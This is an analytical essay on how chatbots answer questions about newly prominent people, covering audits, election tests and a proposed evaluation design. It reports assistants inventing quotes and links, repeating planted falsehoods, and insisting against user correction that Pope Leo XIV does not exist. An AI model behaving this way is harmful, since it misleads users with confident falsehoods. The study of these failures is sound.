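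Anthropic gives Fable 5.1 a stronger instruction against fabrication, telling it to say it doesn't know "rather than guessing". The November prompt for Opus 5 is newer but lacks that sentence, so users can't assume that all current Claude models have the same instructions. These prompts also don't apply to software that other companies build on Anthropic's models through its API. Those companies have to write their own instructions, and some may not mention the cutoff.

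Anthropic also describes individual events in the prompt. In June 2026, the company suspended access to two models because of US export controls. This happened after Opus 5's cutoff, so the prompt includes a notice that describes the events and tells Claude not to deny that the suspension happened. Such a notice can prevent a denial the developer foresees, but no developer can write one for every newly prominent person.

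OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out the company's intentions for models in its own products and those that other developers use through its programming interface. The first version included "Express uncertainty" and "Use the right tool for the job" among its default behaviours, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Both are relevant to newly prominent people, but the headings alone don't settle when a model should search. ChatGPT's reply about Maduro shows how far a product can depart from such principles, and only tests can show how often models behave as their developers intend.

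### From the query to the right person

An assistant that searches needs a query that separates the minister from the swimmer. Suppose the web contains 10,000 pages about the swimmer and 500 about the minister. A random page from this set has about a 5 per cent chance of being about the minister. If adding "justice minister" to the name "Julia Meyer" removes all but ten of the swimmer's pages and none of the minister's, the chance rises to 98 per cent. Search engines don't choose pages at random, and many favour recent news, which should help the minister, but adding her title is still safer than relying on the ranking.

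But the user's question didn't mention her job. An assistant that has never encountered the minister wouldn't know to add it to the search, and one that has learned about the swimmer might add "swimming". The assistant could avoid either mistake by first searching for recent news about the name, then using what it finds to search for her views on bail, but that takes at least two searches for what looks like a simple question.

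Instructions can affect whether a model searches a second time. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared unofficial copies of the prompts for two Claude models. The older prompt, for Fable 5, recommended one tool call for a single fact, three to five for medium tasks and five to ten for deeper research. The newer one replaced these numbers with an instruction to use as many calls as needed and no more. Breunig suggests that the model may have followed the older numbers too literally. If so, dropping them should help with people like Julia Meyer, because the model can keep searching after the first search brings up the wrong person. Breunig compared only the instructions and did not examine the searches the models ran.

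Anthropic's published prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 includes an instruction to search again if the results are off target. The model has to recognise when this happens, which is difficult if the name matches perfectly. An article about the swimmer's court case might even mention bail. A sensible precaution would be to check another detail, such as the person's job or country, before using a page, and to ask the user which Julia Meyer they mean if the question is still ambiguous.

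An assistant might also assume the wrong year, add it to its query, and retrieve articles about the previous minister. Anthropic's apps supply the current date, which should make this less likely, though the experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that it won't always prevent the error.

When an assistant confuses two people with the same name, the mistake may be harder to spot if it comes from a search than if it comes from stored knowledge. The assistant can link to a reputable article that does contain the claim, and only a reader who opens the article will notice that it describes a swimmer rather than the minister. A profile that blends the two people is even harder to spot. If the assistant takes the minister's career from a news report and her age from the swimmer's encyclopedia entry, most of the answer is right, and each part has a genuine source.

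### Why early coverage is easily polluted

An assistant that finds the right person may still find false information about them. When someone first becomes famous, many people want to know their views, but the person has made few public statements in their new role. Anyone can meet that demand with an invented statement, and for a while there may be only a handful of real ones alongside it.

If the web contains three genuine interviews with the minister and two fakes a week after her appointment, 40 per cent of the supposed interviews are false. If a year later there are 150 genuine interviews and ten fakes, the number of fakes has grown fivefold but their share has fallen to about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and a single fake can have far more copies than a real interview, but the example shows why the same kind of source may deserve more suspicion when it concerns a new politician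 than when it concerns an established one.

Less than three weeks after Pope Leo XIV's election, DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined a 36-minute YouTube video in which he seemed to praise Ibrahim Traoré, the military leader of Burkina Faso. Its makers had taken footage of a papal audience with journalists on 12 May, added AI-generated speech and altered the pope's lips to match. The channel admitted that the video was fiction, but only after a long block of text. An assistant that read an excerpt or a summary on another site could easily miss the admission.

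In another clip, Leo appeared to condemn Donald Trump's immigration policies. DW traced it to footage of the same event, where he had spoken in Italian and hadn't mentioned Trump. A third false claim used an unaltered video, so detecting AI-generated media wouldn't have exposed it. A post with more than 12 million views accused Leo of deliberately ignoring an LGBTQ flag, but he had turned away before the flag appeared, and it was actually an Italian peace flag.

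A pope's statements are unusually easy to check because the Vatican publishes his speeches and other texts in full. An assistant could treat the Vatican's website as the main source and be suspicious of any dramatic message that doesn't appear there. A new minister may have only a short official biography, and a murder suspect has no official archive at all. When the archive is small, failing to find a remark is only weak evidence that the person never made it, as the earlier calculation about missing quotations showed.

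Fake pictures also fill gaps in early coverage. After Maduro's capture, supposed photographs of him under armed guard spread before the US government released any official image of him in custody, according to EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*. An assistant that searched promptly would have been right about the capture but could still have described a scene from a fake photograph.

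False coverage can also affect what a model learns in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data end in July 2025, so they could include both the fake messages attributed to Leo and the articles debunking them. Switching off search wouldn't necessarily protect users from early fakes, especially if the training data contained many more copies of a fake than of its correction.

### The Grosu remark

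NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests chatbots on false claims spreading online. One claim in its August 2025 audit was that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". The claim came from a fake report that imitated the Romanian news outlet Digi24 and used AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Desmarais reported for Euronews, in *Which AI chatbot spews the most false information?*, that six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact: Claude, Copilot, Meta's chatbot, Mistral's Le Chat, Perplexity and Pi. Several linked to websites in the Pravda network, a Russian influence operation.

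Assistants that linked to such pages had evidently searched, found the right man and reported what the pages contained, but they had chosen bad sources. A false quotation makes this mistake especially likely because its wording is distinctive. A search for "Grosu flock of sheep" will favour pages that repeat the phrase, while reliable outlets that never heard of the supposed remark will have published nothing that matches. NewsGuard calls this gap a "data void". A user who asks "Why did Grosu call Moldovans sheep?" may therefore lead the assistant to the people who made up the quotation.

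Grosu was already prominent in Moldova but little known elsewhere, so there were probably few English-language pages to contradict the fake. A new minister in a small country would be in a similar position. NewsGuard's report on June 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025) found that false claims can reach chatbots before accurate reporting exists, especially during fast-moving events. That month's topics included the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers.

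NewsGuard also compared chatbots' performance over time. The table combines figures from its reports *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The August debunking figures are what remains after subtracting the other categories from 100%.

| Response | August 2024 | July 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 20% | 35% |
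| Gave no answer | 31% | 5% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 75% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers from 18 to 35 per cent to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined. The figures support this only in part. In August 2024, chatbots answered 69 per cent of the questions and repeated the false claim in 18 per cent, so 26 per cent of their answers were false. If they had answered every question a year later at the same error rate, the share of false answers would have risen to 26 per cent, which accounts for about 8 of the 17 percentage points. The other 9 came from a higher error rate among the answers.

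The higher error rate could reflect unreliable search results, harder claims or changes in the models. NewsGuard chooses new claims each month, and the rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025. An annual comparison made a month earlier might have shown little increase. Chatbots also debunked more claims in August 2025 than a year before, so when they stopped declining to answer, they gave more right answers as well as more wrong ones.

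The results for individual chatbots are even less precise. Desmarais reports error rates of 10 per cent for Claude, 17 per cent for Gemini, 40 per cent for ChatGPT and 57 per cent for Pi. The audit used ten false claims and three styles of prompt, so if NewsGuard sent each prompt once, Claude's rate represents three replies out of 30. The large gap between Claude and Pi is probably real, but the small gaps in the middle of the ranking could easily be due to chance. NewsGuard (2025) normally publishes only combined results, but it named the chatbots in this edition because it considered a year of data robust enough.

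These rates don't estimate how often chatbots are wrong about people in general, because NewsGuard selects claims that are false and spreading, and one of its prompt styles imitates a malicious user trying to bypass safeguards. The audit is better evidence that search can supply a chatbot with a fabricated quotation, and that even the chatbot with the lowest error rate can repeat one.

### Reporting only what the sources contain

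An assistant that finds good pages about the right person can still add details that aren't in them. Suppose an article reports that Julia Meyer has promised to review the bail law. The assistant might say she promised to tighten the law, because her party favours that, or it might put a paraphrase in quotation marks. In *EHQ-3000*, when a supplied document lacked the requested value, models usually didn't give one. But search results often contain something close to the answer, which may make it harder to notice that the answer itself is missing. European broadcasters have audited assistants for errors of this kind.

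In its November 2026 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to describe politicians' positions and "what they have actually said and done". It also allows answers about different politicians to vary with how much is known about each. A short answer about a new minister can therefore be fair, and it need not list as many policy positions as an answer about a politician with a twenty-year record.

Assistants sometimes invent even the links that are supposed to let users check their answers. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems that had answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two were *deep research agents*, which carry out many searches and write a long report. If a link didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.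 They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

| System | Links | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |

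The two research agents together invented 10.7 per cent of their links, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight models with ordinary search. This doesn't show that research agents are always less reliable, because Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' links, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary systems. Gemini's agent gave the most links per question, 113, and had the highest rate of invention, so a long list of sources doesn't guarantee quality.

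Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the addresses of several pages it has read into a plausible new one. OpenAI's agent may avoid this by linking only to pages it has visited, but the researchers couldn't inspect either system to check. None of the broken links from four of OpenAI's ordinary search models were stale, so the researchers classed them all as hallucinated. These models may sometimes have written addresses that didn't come from search results.

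The method is less suitable for newly prominent people. The Wayback Machine doesn't save every page, and a week-old local news story that has since moved or disappeared may never have been archived. If it wasn't, the test would class a real source as invented. Rao and colleagues consider their rates conservative for other reasons, such as leaving out pages that block automated visitors, but a study of breaking news would need to save the pages when the assistant answers.

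Checking links automatically seems to work well. The researchers gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of broken links fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but often kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5 per cent of the links in its final answers still didn't work.

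A working link shows only that a page exists, and the study didn't measure how often quoted text was missing from the page. A program could check quotations by searching the linked page for the exact words. This would catch a sentence that the assistant made up about Julia Meyer's bail policy, but not the remark about Moldovans and sheep, which does appear on the pages that the chatbots cited.

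## Audits and user reports of assistants in everyday use

Most people use a language model through a product with its own instructions, default model and search tool. Auditors test the whole product by asking it questions and checking the answers. Their results reflect what users see, but auditors can seldom tell from them which part of the product failed. User reports cover situations that auditors don't think of, but almost all come from people who noticed something wrong.

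### The European broadcasters' audit

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest audits so far. Between 24 May and 10 June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers didn't choose them to be difficult.

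A team of 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions, plus 353 answers to questions about local and national news, without knowing which assistant wrote each one. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

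Of the 2,709 answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue. Accuracy was a significant problem in 20 per cent and sourcing in 31 per cent. A sourcing problem could mean that an assistant gave a true answer without a source, so the 45 per cent were not necessarily all false.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
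| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini looks much worse than the others mainly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers, so the audit gives little reason to trust one over another on a new minister's career.

The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome, since they were pressing AI companies to change how they use news. Hiding the assistants' names kept the journalists from favouring one over another, but they could still have been too harsh on all of them. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether each significant issue was supported by the evidence. This should have removed some false alarms, but it wouldn't have caught errors the journalists missed.

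### Naming people who have left office

On 28 May 2025, almost three weeks after Leo XIV's election, the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the pope was, and it named Francis. Over the next two days, Gemini and Copilot gave the same answer to the Dutch broadcaster NOS.

The three errors probably had different causes. Copilot linked to the Dutch Wikipedia article on Francis and stated that he had died on 21 April, so it had apparently found a current page but still gave the wrong answer. ChatGPT also cited sources, one of which contained the right answer, according to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025). Gemini gave no links and told the user to look for articles about "Pope Francis" on NOS's website, so it may not have searched.

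The EBU doesn't say how many answers named the wrong pope, but its other figures give a rough range. It lists the six questions that most often led to significant issues other than sourcing and the six that least often did. The pope question is on neither list, so between 18 and 38 per cent of the answers to it had such issues. With 23 sets of answers from four assistants, that is about 17 to 35 of a possible 92 answers, some of which may have named the right pope but lacked context.

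ChatGPT told the German broadcaster DW that Olaf Scholz was chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over, according to DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025). ChatGPT also named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, although Mark Rutte had succeeded him in October 2024. Its default model at the time was GPT-4o, which has a stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023, before these changes of office. Merz and Rutte had been well-known politicians for years, so the model had missed their change of job rather than failed to recognise their names.

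Another error the audit found is closer to the example of the new justice minister. Gemini told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that Paul Van Tigchelt was justice minister after he had left the post. An answer like this omits the new minister rather than inventing facts about her, so a user who hasn't heard of her has no reason to suspect that she exists.

Gemini also produced an outdated denial about Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, who had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days. When Yle asked in Finnish why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user was thinking of a science-fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a very similar answer.

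The journalists checked quotations separately and found significant problems in 12 per cent of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Copilot to 20 per cent for Gemini. In one answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity apparently invented two quotes and altered a third.

ChatGPT credited President Volodymyr Zelensky with calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the source it cited correctly attributed the words to the lesser-known Yulia Svyrydenko, then Ukraine's economy minister. Berman and colleagues' idea that models credit a quotation to the type of person who would have said it could explain this error, but so could a misreading of the source.

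### How far the audit applies to newly prominent people

The EBU's questions were mostly about people who were already famous, such as Donald Trump and Elon Musk. The organisers also had to choose the questions further in advance than the BBC had for an earlier audit, so fewer of them were about breaking stories. The overall rates may therefore be too low for people who have only just entered the news.

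The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. The broadcasters began each question with a request to use their reporting where possible, which may have affected how the assistants chose and cited sources. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted those blocks during the test, so the assistants had access to better material than they usually do.

The products have also changed since the audit. By 16 October 2025, days before the results came out, GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. In the BBC's own evaluations, the share of answers with significant issues had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent between its first audit, in December 2024, and this one. That comparison is imperfect because the questions changed and the first audit used paid versions of some assistants.

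The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. It seems to have had no new results by July 2026, when Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures.

### Candidates in the US midterms

An election makes many people newly prominent at once, and some candidates get little coverage until a few weeks before the vote. Before the US midterms of November 2026, Washington Post reporters Schaul and Duncan (2026) tested six popular chatbots for *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, using addresses from every county in the country. They analysed more than 3,000 guides, about one per county, so the chatbots probably received mostly different addresses. Many of the errors in the guides came from websites the chatbots cited, so search was evidently on for at least some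 guides.

About 41 per cent of the guides named the voter's correct congressional district, about 11 per cent named the wrong one, and 48 per cent named none. Of the guides that named a district, 22 per cent got it wrong. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually didn't name a district.

A voter who gets the wrong district reads about the wrong people, but these rates don't measure how often the chatbots were wrong about candidates. Schaul and Duncan give only examples of those errors. Google's AI Mode put a Maryland address in the wrong district and then said that the congressman Steny Hoyer was facing an unnamed Republican there. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January, and the candidates were Adrian Boafo and Chris Chaffee. As with the Belgian justice minister, the chatbot named the familiar politician and omitted the newcomers.

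Claude made a different kind of mistake about Wyoming by putting real candidates in the wrong race. It introduced its list with "Here's what I can confirm" and named Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. This error is harder to spot than an invented name because a reader who looked up the names would have found two Wyoming politicians who were on the ballot.

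Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to voter-guide websites that seemed to be written by AI. ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Georgia, repeating an error from a site whose owner described himself as "just a guy with a laptop". Such sites could matter most for little-known candidates, because chatbots have fewer news reports about them to draw on. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI tools probably favour candidates with more local press and social media attention. He also said the tools were becoming more accurate.

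Other tests before the midterms reveal less about candidates:

- The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Almost 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). When Forum AI also counted bias and poor sources, 90 per cent failed.
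- For de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report that Politico and other outlets covered, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 2,400 answers, 400 from each of six models. It picked ten states partly for recent changes to their election rules, so the results probably say more about voting procedures than about people.
- States United's *AI and Elections* covers only ChatGPT and Google AI. It describes their answers to common voter questions as incomplete and inconsistent, but increasingly accurate.

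Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that answers can also differ from one user to the next. The researchers she interviewed thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about accuracy. Findings about how chatbots handle elections also go out of date quickly. After the Post contacted the companies, OpenAI and Amazon appeared to change how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides, and Amazon said it had paused the feature.

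### The Quebec election

Three days after Quebec's election on 5 October 2026, two McGill University researchers who had tracked chatbots during the campaign testified to a committee of Canadian MPs. Aengus Bridgman estimated that 40 per cent of Quebec voters had asked a chatbot for election information. Taylor Owen said that in the last three weeks of the campaign, 39 per cent of ChatGPT's voting advice came from an error-filled hobby website that its owner had built with AI.

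The Canadian Press' *Many Quebec voters got false election information from chatbot, MPs hear* (2026) doesn't give the number of questions the researchers asked or the share of answers that were false. Its 39 per cent figure measures how much ChatGPT relied on one bad website, and some of the advice it took from that site may have been correct. Since the advice came from a website, ChatGPT was evidently searching the web, so the problem was its choice of sources.

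Bridgman blamed this partly on Quebec's newsrooms, almost all of which had blocked chatbots from collecting their content. The European broadcasters had lifted similar blocks for their audit, so Quebec may be a better guide to what happens when an assistant can't read the main news sites. Those sites may carry nearly all the reliable coverage of a first-time candidate.

ChatGPT's behaviour also changed during the campaign. Bridgman said it would recommend a political party one day and decline to the next. A researcher who tested it on a single day could have reported either behaviour as typical.

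### The British Columbia candidate

In October 2026, Honieh Barzegari was running for British Columbia's legislature in West Vancouver-Capilano. She was a doctor who had stood for Vancouver's city council in 2022, so she was somewhat known but not famous. About six days before the campaign ended, a fellow canvasser sent her a screenshot from voters who had looked her up on ChatGPT, and it showed a picture of a different woman.

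Barzegari then asked ChatGPT who was running in her district, and had friends in several countries do the same. She said it produced numerous pictures, none of her (Jäger, 2026, *Candidate warns voters not to rely on AI for election info*). Some may have been AI-generated. ChatGPT also illustrated another candidate, Naomi Chocyk, with a photo of her party's leader, but used the right photo for a third, Caroline Elliott.

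Jäger doesn't say how many attempts there were or whether search was on, though it probably was, since ChatGPT identified the candidates in a current election and displayed pictures. Barzegari said her photo was on her party's website and easy to find on Google, but telling ChatGPT to get it from there didn't help. The error was still there on 22 October, four days after she learned of it. Grok, Claude and Gemini answered the same question correctly.

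Nothing indicates that the women in the pictures had names similar to the candidate's, so this may not be a case of namesake confusion. ChatGPT may have chosen the pictures separately from the text. If so, a test that graded only the text would have marked the answer correct. The repeated failures make a one-off glitch unlikely, but one candidate's experience can't show how often ChatGPT makes this mistake with other people.

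Companies can correct individual errors of this kind once they hear about them. Braeden Caley, an MP who had won his seat only in August, told the parliamentary committee that a chatbot had sent would-be volunteers for his campaign to a Conservative office. He said the company, which he didn't name, was very helpful once his team reported the error. This works for a candidate whose campaign watches for errors, but not for a murder suspect or a private person in the news.

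### Denials of Pope Leo XIV in 2026

In *Pope Leo Challenges Trump, AI and the Rich*, the columnist Chua-Eoan (2026) describes asking Gemini and ChatGPT to find Pope Leo XIV's first Christmas message in early January 2026, eight months after his election. Gemini replied that any reference to a Pope Leo XIV seemed to be "a digital hallucination or fictional placeholder". ChatGPT also replied that there was no such pope.

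In February, an Irish Times writer asked ChatGPT to replace a man in a family photo with the pope (*My AI chatbot tried to gaslight me*). It inserted a stranger in papal robes. When the writer pointed out that this wasn't Leo, ChatGPT replied that no pope of that name had ever existed. The writer then told it that Francis had died in 2025, but it cited "verified real-world history" and said it would not present false facts as real.

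These denials can continue for months after the event because products keep running older models. GPT-5's stated cutoff is before Leo's election, so a product running it in February 2026 would still have needed search to identify him as pope. Users find the mistake stranger as more time passes.

The type of request may also have made a search less likely. A product might reasonably search when asked "Who is the pope?" but treat a photo edit as a job for its image tool that needs no search. A failure to search would be harder to excuse in Chua-Eoan's case, since he asked for a published text.

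In both the Irish Times conversation and Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 about the year, the model treated true information as an attempt to mislead it. ChatGPT's last reply suggests that training a model not to spread falsehoods could make an outdated denial harder to correct, because the model applies the rule to whatever it classifies as false. The European broadcasters couldn't have observed this, because they put each question in a new chat and didn't challenge the answer.

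Reports like these can't show how common the denials were. Suppose people ask ChatGPT 100,000 questions a day involving Leo, and it denies his existence once in every 10,000. That is ten denials a day, or about 2,700 over nine months, which is more than enough to account for a few newspaper columns. A rate a hundred times higher would be just as consistent with the columns, because writers who get a correct answer have little reason to report it.

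### Full Fact's tests and the companies' replies

In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking AI models about the false claims its reporters were investigating. The reporters asked a neutrally worded question just before publishing each fact check and repeated it afterwards. They used ChatGPT 5, Grok 4 and three versions of Gemini through the companies' APIs, which developers use to build models into other software. Some answers cited Full Fact's own articles, so at least some of the models could search the web.

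Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so we can't calculate an error rate. Each entry in its list covers one claim, and several entries name two or more models, so there were more than 39 wrong answers. Most were about fake or mislabelled pictures and videos rather than facts about people.

The clearest case of a newly prominent person is Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor of New York in January 2026. Full Fact asked Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned him from the UK. Grok correctly replied that Starmer hadn't, but falsely added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". When Full Fact asked again after publishing its article, Grok no longer made that claim but now denied that Mamdani was mayor of New York.

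Grok 4's stated cutoff is November 2024, a year before Mamdani won the election, which may explain the second error. Grok may have invented the first or found it online. A new fact check corrected the point it addressed but did not make the model reliable about Mamdani in general.

OpenAI told Full Fact that it took the examples seriously, but that tests through an API don't reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. Google said Full Fact had used "out-of-date Gemini models" through a developer channel that most people don't use. X didn't respond about Grok.

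The companies are right that the two routes differ, since their apps add instructions, the current date and their own search rules. Full Fact acknowledges that it can't tell which models people are using in the apps. But the apps aren't necessarily more accurate. The European broadcasters tested the free consumer versions and still found invented quotes and former office-holders presented as current ones. Many people also use these models through other companies' software, as Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* noted about a similar test in 2024.

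Google's complaint about old models explains only some of the errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact describes as part of Google's latest generation, appears in nine of the 39 entries. Google also said that answers on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims when it retested them, but it ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, when the fact checks were already online. In Full Fact's own second round, several models gave corrected answers that cited those articles. Google's retest therefore doesn't show how the Gemini website would have answered on the first day, when people are most likely to ask about someone new.

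OpenAI also objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the pictures or videos. This is a fair criticism of the image tests, since a model can't identify a video it can't open, but ChatGPT could have responded that it couldn't open the video. Instead, it matched a clip of a fire in Glasgow to footage that an Israeli outlet had supposedly posted on 26 October 2024, and named a street in Tel Aviv.

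Neither company's reply applies to Grok, which appears in 26 of the 39 entries and made both errors about Mamdani. Full Fact could test how much the choice of app or API affects the answer by putting the same question to both at the same moment, before it publishes its article.

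## How to build a test for newly prominent people

No published study appears to group real people by how long before or after a model's cutoff they became famous and then count what the model invents about them, though two studies from 2026 come close. This section therefore proposes a design that borrows from those two studies and several others.

### The closest existing studies

In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools, papers and other subjects. Each prompt gave a name and a short description, such as a job and employer, and told the model to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the subject. Another model judged whether the reply contained a specific true fact that the description hadn't given away. A subject's score is the share of the 36 models that produced such a fact. Invented people scored 0.02 or less.

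For each of two groups in the study, the members' names first appeared together on a known date. The technical report for the model DeepSeek-V3 listed its authors in December 2024, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 listed its contributors in August 2025. The models' training cutoffs ran from October 2023 to March 2026, so only some models could have trained on each list. The DeepSeek authors scored 0.01 with models whose cutoffs came before their list and 0.12 with models whose cutoffs came after it. The GPT-5 contributors scored about 0.05 whether the cutoffs came before or after their list.

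Being listed among dozens of authors didn't make these people famous, so they are more like the regional judge before her appointment than after it. The score also counts both an invented biography and an answer of "unknown" as failures to recognise the person, so it can't show how often the models fabricated.

*When the Text Is Silent* tested GPT-5.6 Luna on 995 people whose English Wikipedia articles had the most views between October 2025 and October 2026. The researchers separated people with sustained attention from those with a one-month spike in page views. They gave the model short texts that mentioned a person but not their occupation, and asked it to label only what the text supported. For people with sustained attention, the model filled in the real occupation 31 percentage points more often than it did for invented names. For people with a one-month spike, the difference was 7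 points.

This suggests that models learn less about people whose fame is brief. But a spike can also come from the death or new film of someone who has been famous for decades, and the researchers didn't compare the dates of the spikes with the models' cutoffs. The three models they tested recognised 93 to 99 per cent of the 995 people, so few of those people can have been new to the models.

### Dating a person's rise

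A tester needs a fixed rule for when someone became prominent. For example, the date could be the first day when page views over the next 30 days average at least 1,000 a day and at least ten times the previous year's average. Any such threshold is arbitrary, so the tester should choose it before seeing the models' answers.

Wikipedia page views can be missing when they are most needed, because a murder suspect may have no article on the day many people start asking about them. *How much is Wikipedia Lagging Behind News?* (2017) measured the delay between the first news report of an event and its Wikipedia page. News counts avoid this delay but can include other people with the same name. Li and Shi compared the two measures for 258 news events. GDELT, a database of news coverage, gave them usable counts for only 118, and the correlation with page views was just 0.33.

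It would be safest to calculate both dates, accept people whose dates fall within a month of each other, and check the rest by hand. *Early Discovery of Emerging Entities in Microblogs* (2019) defines something as emerging while people still write about it as if their readers have never heard of it, which is a useful criterion for the manual check. By this standard, the made-up minister Julia Meyer is emerging as long as reporters have to explain who she is.

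In Li and Shi's news events, peak daily views predicted recognition much better than how long interest lasted, so the tester should record the peak as well as the date.

The test should count coverage before the model's training cutoff separately from later coverage. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counted page views only up to the end of its model's training data, because interest in some subjects, such as Greenland, grew later. For Meyer, coverage up to the cutoff approximates what the model could have learned, and later coverage approximates how many users will ask about her. With the earlier count, the test could also check directly whether a few articles about someone cause more fabrication than none.

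### Groups and controls

The groups below are defined by each model's effective cutoff, so the same person can belong to different groups for different models.

| Group | When attention rose | What the group tests |
|---|---|---|
| New, before the cutoff | Up to 6 months before | Answers based on a little recent coverage |
| New, after the cutoff | Up to 6 months after | Answers with no record of the rise |
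| Long famous | At least 5 years before | Needless abstention |
| Permanently obscure | Never | Answers about a real person with little coverage |
| Invented | Never | Willingness to describe someone who doesn't exist |

The boundaries are approximate, since Pęzik and colleagues found more than one drop in many models' knowledge. The tester should also record how many days from the cutoff each person became prominent, and repeat the analysis with the stated cutoff.

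Each newly prominent person needs matched controls. For Meyer, these could be a long-serving minister from her country, a regional judge who had similar coverage before the cutoff, and an invented judge. The regional judge also helps check the design. If a model's data end before Meyer's appointment, they can't show that she became famous and the regional judge didn't. Without search, questions that give only a name and former job should therefore produce similar results for newly prominent people and their obscure controls. A clear difference would suggest that the cutoff date is wrong or the matching is poor.

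Invented names shouldn't resemble famous ones. *When the Text Is Silent* found that when a famous name was changed by one letter, the three models' responses mentioned the resemblance in 66 to 95 per cent of cases. Near-copies like these are better for testing namesake confusion.

To find candidates, a tester could adapt the method of *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (2024), which selected recent pages from the 100 most-edited Wikipedia pages of each month. That project kept only well-developed articles, which would exclude many people with only a week of coverage. Filtering by occupation in a database would also exclude many people, since *The Birth of Collective Memories* (2017) found a category for only half of its 79,482 newly emerging subjects. The tester should also save each month's list at the time, because a list made a year later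 may omit people the public has forgotten.

### Asking successive models about the same person

People who became famous before a model's cutoff may differ in other ways from those who became famous after it. For example, one group might include more ministers or more people with common names. A stronger comparison is to ask several models the same questions about one person, with some cutoffs before that person became famous and some after. For Robert Prevost, the models could be Claude Sonnet 4, whose data end before his election as pope, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose data end weeks after it, and Claude Opus 5, whose data end a year after it.

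Newer models may improve for other reasons, though. In most of the established groups that Li and Shi tested, recognition rose by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 for each year that the cutoff was later. This was true even of a group that included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who was well known long before any of the cutoffs. The usual solution is to subtract the change in a comparison group:

effect of passing the cutoff = change for people who rose between the cutoffs − change for the comparison group

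People who became famous after *both* cutoffs make a good comparison group, because neither model has any record of their rise. Suppose that fabrication falls from 30 to 12 per cent for people who rose between the cutoffs, and from 30 to 24 per cent for those who rose after both. General changes in the model then explain about 6 points of the 18-point fall, and learning about the people explains about 12. (These figures are invented.)

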